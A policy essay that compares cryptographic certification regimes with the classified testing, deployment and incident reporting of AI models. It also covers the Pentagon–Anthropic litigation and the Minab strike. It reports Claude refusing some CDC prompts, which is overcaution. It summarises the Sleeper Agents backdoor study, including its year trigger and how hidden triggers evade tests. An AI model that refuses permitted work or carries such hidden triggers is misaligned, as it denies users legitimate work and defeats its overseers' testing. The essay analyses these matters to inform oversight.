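2. The module goes through algorithm tests. A NIST server supplies inputs, the module returns outputs, and the server compares them with the correct ones. The resulting certificate covers each algorithm in each operating environment. Geomys, which maintains the cryptography of the programming language Go, received one with 3,366 rows.
3. The module's source of randomness needs a certificate of its own. Geomys had finished its algorithm and functional tests but could not submit its module until that certificate arrived.
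4. The laboratory checks the module's design and behavior and sends its report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which NIST's *Modules In Process* page names as joint reviewers.
5. The laboratory pays a fee and the module waits for a reviewer. The reviewers send comments, which the laboratory and the vendor answer.
6. NIST publishes a certificate naming the module and its version, with a document that explains how to run it in its approved mode.

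When a module fails an algorithm test, the vendor's engineers can learn which input produced the wrong output. They correct the code and the laboratory runs the test again. The public doesn't see the failure. At most, it sees on NIST's *Modules In Process List* that a module is, for instance, waiting for the laboratory to resolve a comment, and the vendor and the laboratory decide whether to appear on that list. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. The government's review is the main protection against this and also where the delays build up.

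Waits for FIPS 140-3 reviews had reached 728 days by May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then began issuing interim validations, but Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, judged that they had not shortened waits much. He counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole program. The program had issued a total of seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, longer than a certificate normally lasts.

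The program aimed to have no queue by the middle of 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 entries on its list on 24 July 2026, and a later sec-certs snapshot shows 217 on 10 August. These totals include modules already under review. Accounts of the remaining wait conflict. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the queue at close to two years and the cost of certification at over $200,000, while Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reports significant progress on the backlog. An AI model could go out of use before a wait of close to two years ended.

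### Classified certification by the NSA

Equipment that protects classified data on its own normally needs the NSA's "Type 1" certification. The agency restricts access to the requirements and results, and the cipher may be secret. An outsider usually learns only that a device is certified and the highest classification level of the information it may carry. But the manufacturers are cleared contractors, so the NSA can tell their engineers exactly what failed. The engineers then fix the design and resubmit it.

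*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) is the best public description of how the NSA tests a cipher. Skipjack was a secret cipher from the same family as those that protect classified data. The NSA produced the initial design in 1987, using structures that its mathematicians had already studied for years. Dozens of evaluators then tried to break it, many of them for at least a year, whereas some outside testers of AI models have had less than a week. The agency also brought in less experienced analysts who had not absorbed the usual approaches. The designers removed features that resembled known weaknesses, even if nobody could exploit them.

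The NSA's current test of AI models combines awkward features of both systems. Its requirements are as restricted as those for Type 1 equipment, but many of the engineers who would repair a model have no clearance, as is usual in FIPS validation.

### Commercial Solutions for Classified

The NSA also runs a program that protects classified data with ordinary commercial products. In 2012 the agency promoted it as a way to deploy secure communications "in months, not years". The NSA publishes designs, called capability packages, for uses such as connecting phones to a classified network. Each design uses two layers of encryption, so an attacker has to defeat both.

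Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each product. If the flaws are independent, the chance of finding one in both is 0.25 percent. If both products contain the same faulty software, the chance is still 5 percent. The NSA therefore asks for products from different manufacturers, or for evidence that one manufacturer's two products have significantly different code.

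Independent laboratories test each product against public requirements. Under the US program, testing can take less than 90 days and must not take more than 180, though it may take longer in other countries. The agency that wants to use the design chooses products from an approved list, builds the system, tests it and registers it with the NSA. Registration lasts a year. The agency has to report any change that takes the system outside the published design. If the NSA has since moved a product to an archive list, the agency must replace it when renewing the registration, or sooner if the risk requires it.

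Each public design also has a classified risk assessment, which cleared users can download from secret networks (NSA's *Capability Packages*). A company that builds these systems needs at least one cleared team member who can read the assessment. A senior NSA official accepts the risk in the design, and an official at the agency using the system has to make sure the installed version matches the design.

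| | FIPS 140-3 | NSA Type 1 certification | Commercial Solutions for Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Public | Restricted | Public, with a classified risk assessment |
| Testers | Private laboratories, then government reviewers | The NSA | Private laboratories for products; the using agency for the complete system |
| Who sees failures | The laboratory, the vendor and the reviewers | The NSA and the cleared manufacturer | The laboratory and vendor; cleared users and builders for classified risks |
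| How vendors repair them | Correct the module and repeat the failed test | Cleared engineers correct the design | Patch the product; users install the patch or switch to another approved product |
| What outsiders see | Certificate, version and instructions for use | That the device has certification, and for what level | Approved designs and products, but not the risk assessments |
| Duration | Normally five years | The NSA decides | One year for each registered system |

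An evaluator of AI models could copy this division of labor. It could publish a test design and harness, let accredited laboratories run the unclassified part, and have staff with security clearances add the secret tasks and write the risk assessment. Most of a vendor's failures would then occur in a test its engineers could see.

### DES and Skipjack

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US adopted in 1977. The algorithm was public, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for its design secret. Critics were most suspicious of the S-boxes, tables that replace one group of bits with another, because the NSA had been involved in designing them and might have hidden a weakness in them. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new way of attacking ciphers, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don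 Coppersmith of IBM explained why in 1994. His team had known of the attack by 1974, had designed the S-boxes to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

So the secret criteria were sound, at least against the attacks the designers knew about. DES was less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, which was first made public in 1993. The practical weakness of DES was its short 56-bit key, whose length had never been secret. According to an NSA history, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and IBM a 64-bit one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

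The closest precedent for letting outsiders review a classified AI test is the review of Skipjack, a cipher with an 80-bit key that was classified Secret. Skipjack was part of a scheme the White House announced in April 1993, best known for its Clipper chip, that would encrypt calls but let the police listen in with legal authorization. NIST invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher, and five accepted. They had to obtain clearances and report publicly without revealing how it worked.

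They met for three days in June and three in July and published their report on 28 July. They could not match the NSA's years of work in that time, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some of their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from the agency's staff. They followed Kerckhoffs in assuming that an attacker knew the algorithm, and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Trying every key would take about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much work as for DES. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 36 years as breaking DES did in 1993.

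The five reviewers' judgment of the cipher has held up, though the margin of safety was thinner than their report suggested. When the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher.

But the independent experts had put off reviewing the rest of the system until a final report. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in that part without knowing how Skipjack worked. Every device had to send an extra block of data from which the police could recover the key to the conversation. The receiving device checked that block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze could make a device try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and that block would give the police nothing useful. The flaw did not expose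 anyone's messages, but it defeated the purpose of the scheme. A reader who remembered only that experts had approved Clipper would have misunderstood what they had examined.

### Dual EC DRBG

Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, and Dual EC DRBG was a standard method of generating them. The NSA supplied it. The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a large number *s* is easy, but working out *s* from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps, in which x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

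output = x(*s*·*Q*), without its first 16 bits

next *s* = x(*s*·*P*)

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *d*·*Q*. An attacker with *d* sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point *R* = *s*·*Q*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*·*R* = *s*·*d*·*Q* = *s*·*P*

and the horizontal coordinate of that point is the generator's next secret number. The attacker can check the guess against the next output and then predict everything that follows.

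People involved in the standard knew of the danger before publication. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked by email where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, replied that generating *Q* another way would have avoided the problem, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had told him not to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) includes these emails. By 2005 a researcher at Microsoft had reported the possible back door to one of the standards committees. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for FIPS certificates.

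NIST published the standard in June 2006. Two Microsoft researchers described the possible back door publicly in August 2007, but NIST kept the method because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013 newspapers reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the back door, and NIST told users to stop. About 70 government vendors were still using the method, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014.

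Certification did not catch the problem because laboratories tested whether a module followed the standard, and the suspected back door was in the standard. Certification could even make matters worse, because the standard allowed users to generate their own points, but the developers of the widely used OpenSSL software found that a module had to use the NSA's points to get a certificate. OpenSSL's own certified version passed the official tests despite a bug that stopped the generator from working at all in normal use.

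In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), the NIST cryptographer Kelsey blames the weak Dual EC DRBG standard on NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise NIST lacked, and on an editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism. NIST now identifies the NSA's contributions and requires public review of NIST's algorithms. Kelsey thought such changes would mostly be insufficient unless NIST had more independent experts. NIST's advisers likewise concluded that the agency must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. CAISI is in a similar position today if it relies on the NSA for secret tasks that CAISI's own staff cannot judge.

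### TETRA and TEA1

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use around the world. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of it but kept the ciphers secret. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. One of the ciphers, TEA1, dates from 1996 or 1997, and according to Crypto Museum only members of ETSI's own expert group evaluated it.

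Three Dutch researchers extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and published their analysis in August 2023. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), shows that TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but immediately compresses it to 32 bits. One ordinary graphics card tried every 32-bit key in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

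The reduction was deliberate, and Crypto Museum reports that it was clearly visible in the secret specification. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that an exportable cipher could not have had the full strength, although he did not accept the term "back door" (Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). Manufacturers knew about the weaker key, but a railway that bought the radios could not have learned of it from public sources. Meijer and colleagues point out that nondisclosure agreements hinder honest researchers more than spies. They also found a serious flaw in the published part of the standard, and suspect that nobody had noticed it because the secret ciphers discouraged people from studying the system.

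ETSI (2023) announced in November that it would publish all the ciphers, including three new ones it had planned to keep secret. Openness has not solved every problem. Researchers later found that one of ETSI's repairs didn't work, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). The Stack reports that one option in an additional layer of encryption for TETRA cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

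Secret design produced two good ciphers and two bad ones in these cases, but we can't estimate a failure rate from them, because outsiders learn about a secret design only when someone declassifies, leaks or extracts it. In both bad cases, insiders already knew about the weakness or had been warned, so more cleared reviewers might not have helped. Users of TEA1 needed someone to tell them the effective size of the key.

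### What a certificate should state

Each of these failures points to something that an AI certificate should include.

| Entry | Experience in cryptography | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | FIPS certificates name the exact module version | The model's identifier and a hash of its weights |
| Configuration | A product could include Dual EC without using it by default | The safeguards, system prompt, tools and settings for which the result holds |
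| Scope | The Skipjack review did not cover the rest of Clipper | The abilities and parts of the product that the evaluator tested, and the obvious ones it did not |
| Strength of evidence | TEA1's 80-bit key had a real strength of 32 bits | The number of tasks and attempts, the testers' time with the model, and the margin of error |
| Basis | NIST relied on the NSA's word about *P* and *Q* | Who wrote the tasks, who checked the answer key, and what the evaluator accepted from the vendor without checking |
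| Expiry | A registered commercial system has to renew every year | A fixed date |
| Events that void it | A change can take a system outside its approved design | New weights, weaker safeguards, new tools, or a serious error in the test |
| Status | NIST distinguishes active, historical and revoked certificates | A public register that says whether the certificate is still valid |

Configuration needs the most care. When NIST (2014) withdrew Dual EC, it had to advise buyers to ask vendors whether their products relied on it, because the list of validated modules showed only which ones contained it. Small changes can also matter a great deal. In 2015 the network company Juniper announced that someone had put unauthorized code into its products. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, reports that changing one of the Dual EC parameters was enough to let an eavesdropper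 decrypt private connections. A certificate that named only the algorithm would have been the same before and after that change. For an AI model, the equivalent could be one altered line in the system prompt.

Five years would be far too long for an AI certificate. Even if the weights stay the same, people keep finding better ways to use a model, so an old test result can understate the model's abilities. A reasonable starting point would be for certificates to expire after six months, or when a new version is released if that comes sooner. The government reaffirmed the DES cipher in 1993, and within five years anyone with $250,000 could break it. Renewing an AI certificate should therefore include new attempts to make the model fail.

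The rules also have to specify which changes are harmless. A vendor of encryption software can often change something unrelated to security without repeating the whole validation. An AI vendor can likewise change a model's price or the look of its website without a new evaluation. But any further training can affect behavior unrelated to its purpose, so new weights should at least require a short re-test before the certificate applies to them. The vendor should have to report such changes, as users of the NSA's commercial program do, because the evaluator may not notice them.

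Some entries may be secret. An agency might be unable to list the abilities it tested without revealing what it fears. It can put those details in a classified annex, but the public part should say that the scope is incomplete. Otherwise readers may assume that the certificate covers everything, as they could with Clipper.

### Where a model differs from a cipher

A cipher's specification defines exactly one correct output for each key and message, so a NIST server can generate new test inputs indefinitely, and a single wrong output proves that the module is faulty. Contamination is hardly a problem, since a program that gets every new input right has implemented the cipher. A language model has no such specification, so people have to write and check new test items. Two different answers may both be good, and the same prompt may produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on another.

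A certificate for a model therefore has to be a statistical claim. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent trials with randomly chosen prompts of a given kind, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below 1 percent. This is weak evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker who searches for prompts that work. OpenSSL's faulty random number generator shows that official tests can miss a failure even when the specification is exact.

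AI evaluation has more in common with breaking ciphers than with validating cryptographic modules. Nobody has proved the standard ciphers are secure, but cryptographers trust them because many capable people have attacked them publicly for years and failed. An evaluator who can't get a model to design a weapon has the same kind of evidence, but much less of it, because fewer people have tried and only for a few weeks.

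AI evaluators also can't follow Kerckhoffs's principle as far as cryptographers can, because published sample tasks can contaminate the next model's training data, while publishing a cipher doesn't change the cipher.

The comparison works much better for the harness around the model, which is ordinary software. The evaluator can specify that it should give the model the stated time and tools, record every answer and apply the scoring rules. An accredited laboratory could test the harness with known inputs and certify that exact version without seeing any of the classified tasks. The evaluator could then use it for the classified test, and everyone would have one less possible source of error to worry about.

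## When the model's real use is classified too

A certificate describes how a model did on the tasks in a test. An agency may then use the model for different work that it keeps secret from the vendor, and sometimes from the evaluator too. Suppose 90 percent of a test is summarizing reports in English, which the model does correctly 97 percent of the time, and 10 percent is reading messages in a regional dialect, which it does correctly 60 percent of the time. The model scores about 93 percent. If the agency's real work is 70 percent dialect messages and 30 percent English reports, the model will be right only about 71 percent of the time. More training on the dialect could help, but a vendor that sees only the test score has no reason to provide it.

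Heavy use also exposes faults that are too rare for a test to find. Even after 300 trials without a failure, as in the earlier example, the true failure rate could be just under 1 percent. At that rate, an agency that runs the model 5,000 times a day would get almost 50 failures daily. Vendors find many such faults in commercial use through customers' complaints and their own logs. When the use is classified, the logs stay on the agency's network, and the vendor may first hear of a serious accident from the press.

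### How a model reaches a classified network

The most detailed public account of a classified deployment is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Much of the technical detail comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government offered no evidence against it.

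US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic can't open the copy, change it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores, so they are useful only if someone in the government reads them.

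The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance lets the company support classified projects, but its engineers still need official permission to see any particular log. In practice, Anthropic depends on the feedback and requests that the Pentagon chooses to send.

To change an installed model, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, because it can't patch a model the way a software company patches a program. Before anyone uses the replacement, the cloud companies and the Pentagon check its security and try it on prompts that imitate real work, comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The platform's operator can change other things, such as the system prompt or the documents the model can search, without a new model. A fault in one of those may be quick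 to fix, but Anthropic can't fix it from outside.

Other vendors have made similar agreements. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, were among the companies that would supply AI for its classified networks. These agreements don't mean the models are already in use. OpenAI, which had announced its deal in February, said it would keep its own safeguards and involve cleared OpenAI staff. Those staff might see more than Anthropic's do, but OpenAI has not said which logs they can read. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic.

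### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the strike killed at least 123 children and that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had recommended the site as a target.

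The public knows the suspected causes only through the press. Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also mentions ignored warnings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), by the newsletter writer Erfan, relays Bloomberg's findings, but its headline names only AI, which was one of several causes the officials gave. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not check what the officials said or how much weight the review gave to each cause.

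Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, as The Next Web reported. His answer fits the arrangement described in court, under which Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, but it isn't evidence for or against Claude's involvement.

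An investigator with full access would have to distinguish between several possible faults, because different people would have to fix each one. The table is a general guide to accidents of this kind and does not describe what happened at Minab.

| Possible fault | Evidence needed | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Old images or records | The date of everything the system used | The agency that maintains the data |
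| A search tool that picked the wrong record | Logs of what it retrieved and why | The contractor that built the platform |
| A wrong inference by the model | The prompt, the response and repeated runs | The model's vendor |
| A warning that nobody acted on | Messages and the times at which people read them | The military command |
| Too little checking by people | How long reviewers spent and what they looked at | The military command |

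The vendor could repair only the third fault, and it would need evidence that the military holds. A high score on reading satellite images would not have ruled out any of the others. A model can describe an image perfectly even when the image is years out of date. An operational test with the real users and their data has a better chance of finding such a fault.

An evaluator would also want to test the reviewers at the pace of a real operation, since people who catch a model's mistakes in a quiet office may miss them when hundreds of recommendations arrive at once. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. Planners may have prepared many of those targets earlier, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each.

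### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The day before the strike, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

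The Pentagon's first argument was about Anthropic's control over Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits, and no commander would want to depend on such a call. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which left officials wondering whether the software might stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

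Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that military planners face too much uncertainty when a vendor they rely on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

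Anthropic answered that it cannot reach a deployed model. Its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could stop buying a product that didn't meet its needs without labeling the company a danger, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). During the California case, the government shifted from claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation to arguing that the company might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

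On 27 August, Lin set aside one of the two designations. The law behind it concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning to do either. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. According to news reports, the NSA began using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April, and Lin thought such cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

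On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

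The majority were not persuaded by the point that Anthropic can't reach a deployed model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberately deceptive acts, which would not include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

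The ruling still stands, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

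### Why the power to repair is also a risk

A vendor repairs a model by training a new version, and a vendor that wanted to plant a hidden fault would do it the same way. An agency that refused all new versions would be safe from a hostile change, but its model would keep every known fault and fall further behind newer models each month.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the refusals as evidence against the company, but Lin noted that nothing in the record suggested malice or negligence, or that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. The incident shows that a vendor's choices can stop government work, and that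 the vendor could help remove the obstacle once someone told it what had happened. This was much easier because the work was not classified.

Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests every new version of Claude before using it, and that the record didn't explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. A good technical reason, not given in Michael's memo, is that the change might affect the model's behavior only on prompts the tests don't include. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. If one prompt in 10,000 triggered a hidden fault, a test with 1,000 random prompts would have about a 10 percent chance of including a trigger.

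Any vendor, not just Anthropic, could plant such a fault, as could a single dishonest employee. The technical argument therefore supports stricter checks on every new model. It doesn't by itself justify excluding one company, which depends on whether officials have good reason to trust that company less than its competitors and on how much a court should defer to their judgment.

An agency can make the vendor's influence safer and still receive repairs. It can choose when to install a new version and avoid doing so during an operation. It can ask the vendor for a written account of what changed, run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keep the old one ready in case the new one fails. These steps would not reliably catch a well-hidden trigger, but they would catch most honest mistakes, which are probably far more common.

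### What agencies must test and what they must publish

The most detailed US rules for an agency's own secret uses of AI are in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024. For uses classed as high-impact under the framework, an agency must assess the risks beforehand, test the system under realistic conditions and keep monitoring it afterwards. The agency must also guard against users relying too much on the system and give staff a way to report unsafe uses. A senior AI official can waive some requirements. Current directives may have changed these duties, so an agency should check those directives before relying on the 2024 text.

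The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's separate rules for autonomous weapons, requires realistic tests of these weapons and new tests after a software change. Those rules are a good model for re-testing after a repair. But the directive covers weapons, so it generally wouldn't apply to software that only recommends targets to people.

The 2024 framework also requires agencies to make a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, which goes to the White House and isn't meant for the public. A separate Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-21 (2025), requires most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses, and the memorandum doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system, such as one for intelligence work, commanding troops or controlling weapons. Other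 agencies can leave out a use if the law or government policy prevents them from sharing it.

A reader could therefore expect a public inventory to include the CDC's use of a chatbot but not a targeting system like Maven. The inventories also leave out accidents. If an agency stops listing a model, a reader can't tell whether the model failed, a contract ended, or the work became secret.

### A route for reporting incidents

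An agency could report failures to the vendor without revealing what it was doing. The process would have five steps:

1. **Local log.** The classified network records each prompt and response, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the documents the model used and their dates, and what the user did next.
2. **Cleared triage.** A team from outside the unit involved reruns the case many times and works out whether the fault lies in the data, the software, the model or the way people used it. It can suspend that use of the model at once.
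3. **Sanitized report.** The team describes the fault without the secret content, and an official with classification authority approves the description. The report goes to the vendor, the contractor that runs the platform and other agencies that use the same model.
4. **Vendor fix.** The vendor reproduces the fault with public material, finds the cause and supplies a new version or a change to the settings.
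5. **Re-test.** The agency tries the repair on the original secret case and on work that the old version did well, then decides whether to install it.

Suppose an analyst notices that a summary of a long intercepted conversation has turned "we will not attack" into "we will attack". The triage team runs the same file 50 times and gets the error seven times. The team finds that the model makes the mistake only when the word "not" comes late in a very long text. The vendor needs to know that, as well as the length of the text and the settings, but not who was talking. Its engineers can look for the same error in public court transcripts.

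After the repair, the team runs the original file another 50 times and sees no errors. If the repair had made no difference, the chance of 50 runs without an error would be 0.86⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1,900, so it almost certainly helped. But the true error rate on that file could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a message about an attack, the agency should run many more trials and have a person check the original text.

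The process can fail at the start if nobody notices the error. A wrong summary may read as well as a right one, and an intelligence analyst may never learn what was really said. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of ordinary work as well as the cases users report. They also need the older versions of the model, because if a case no longer fails on a new version, the original cause may remain unexplained.

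Triage can fail if the team answers to the commander whose unit made the mistake. The unit has an incentive to blame the model, and the vendor has one to blame the users. The team should keep the evidence for each possible cause and let a cleared reviewer from another agency challenge its conclusion.

The sanitized report can take too long or lose important details. In the example, a report that said only "errors in translation" would mislead the vendor. A report can also reach a contractor but not the vendor, since the vendor may have no direct contract with the agency, so the agency should send the vendor a copy itself and ask for a reply by a fixed date. If the official rejects the wording, the vendor should at least hear that an undisclosed fault exists.

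A vendor may understand the fault but not repair the version the agency uses, since it may already have replaced that version for its commercial customers. The next version may fix the fault but introduce new ones, and re-testing can take weeks on a busy classified network. Until the re-test is finished, the agency should stop using the model for the affected task or require a second person to check each result against the source.

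The vendor and the agency may also no longer be working together. When the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, some were still using it after the government had called its maker a security risk. Amodei had offered to help with a transition, but an official might hesitate to send fault reports to a company the government had described that way. Contracts should require both sides to keep reporting and repairing serious faults until the agency has removed the last copy.

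## Reporting to legislators and the public

Legislators decide whether to fund classified evaluations, and the public relies on the evaluations to catch dangerous models, but hardly anyone in either group will see the tasks. They have to judge a testing program by its published rules, any results the government releases, and the accounts of cleared people who have examined it. The Trump administration has released very little about its test under Executive Order 14409. It has withheld the rules for vendors as well as the tasks, and it reportedly told its civilian testing center to stop publishing reports.

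### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. In May, the Commerce Department had also removed, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

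Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role in testing, raised an early objection. On 30 June he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", as his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

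Despite the halt, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. He asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the center's reports. If a government published alarming results about foreign models but withheld those about domestic ones, it would give the public a distorted picture, though one report on Kimi K3 doesn't establish that this is the policy.

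CAISI's reports could have provided some public check on the NSA's secret results. If CAISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders have no official result to compare with their own.

### Who CAISI's staff answer to

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, would transfer to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center.

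On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job in April within days of being hired, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

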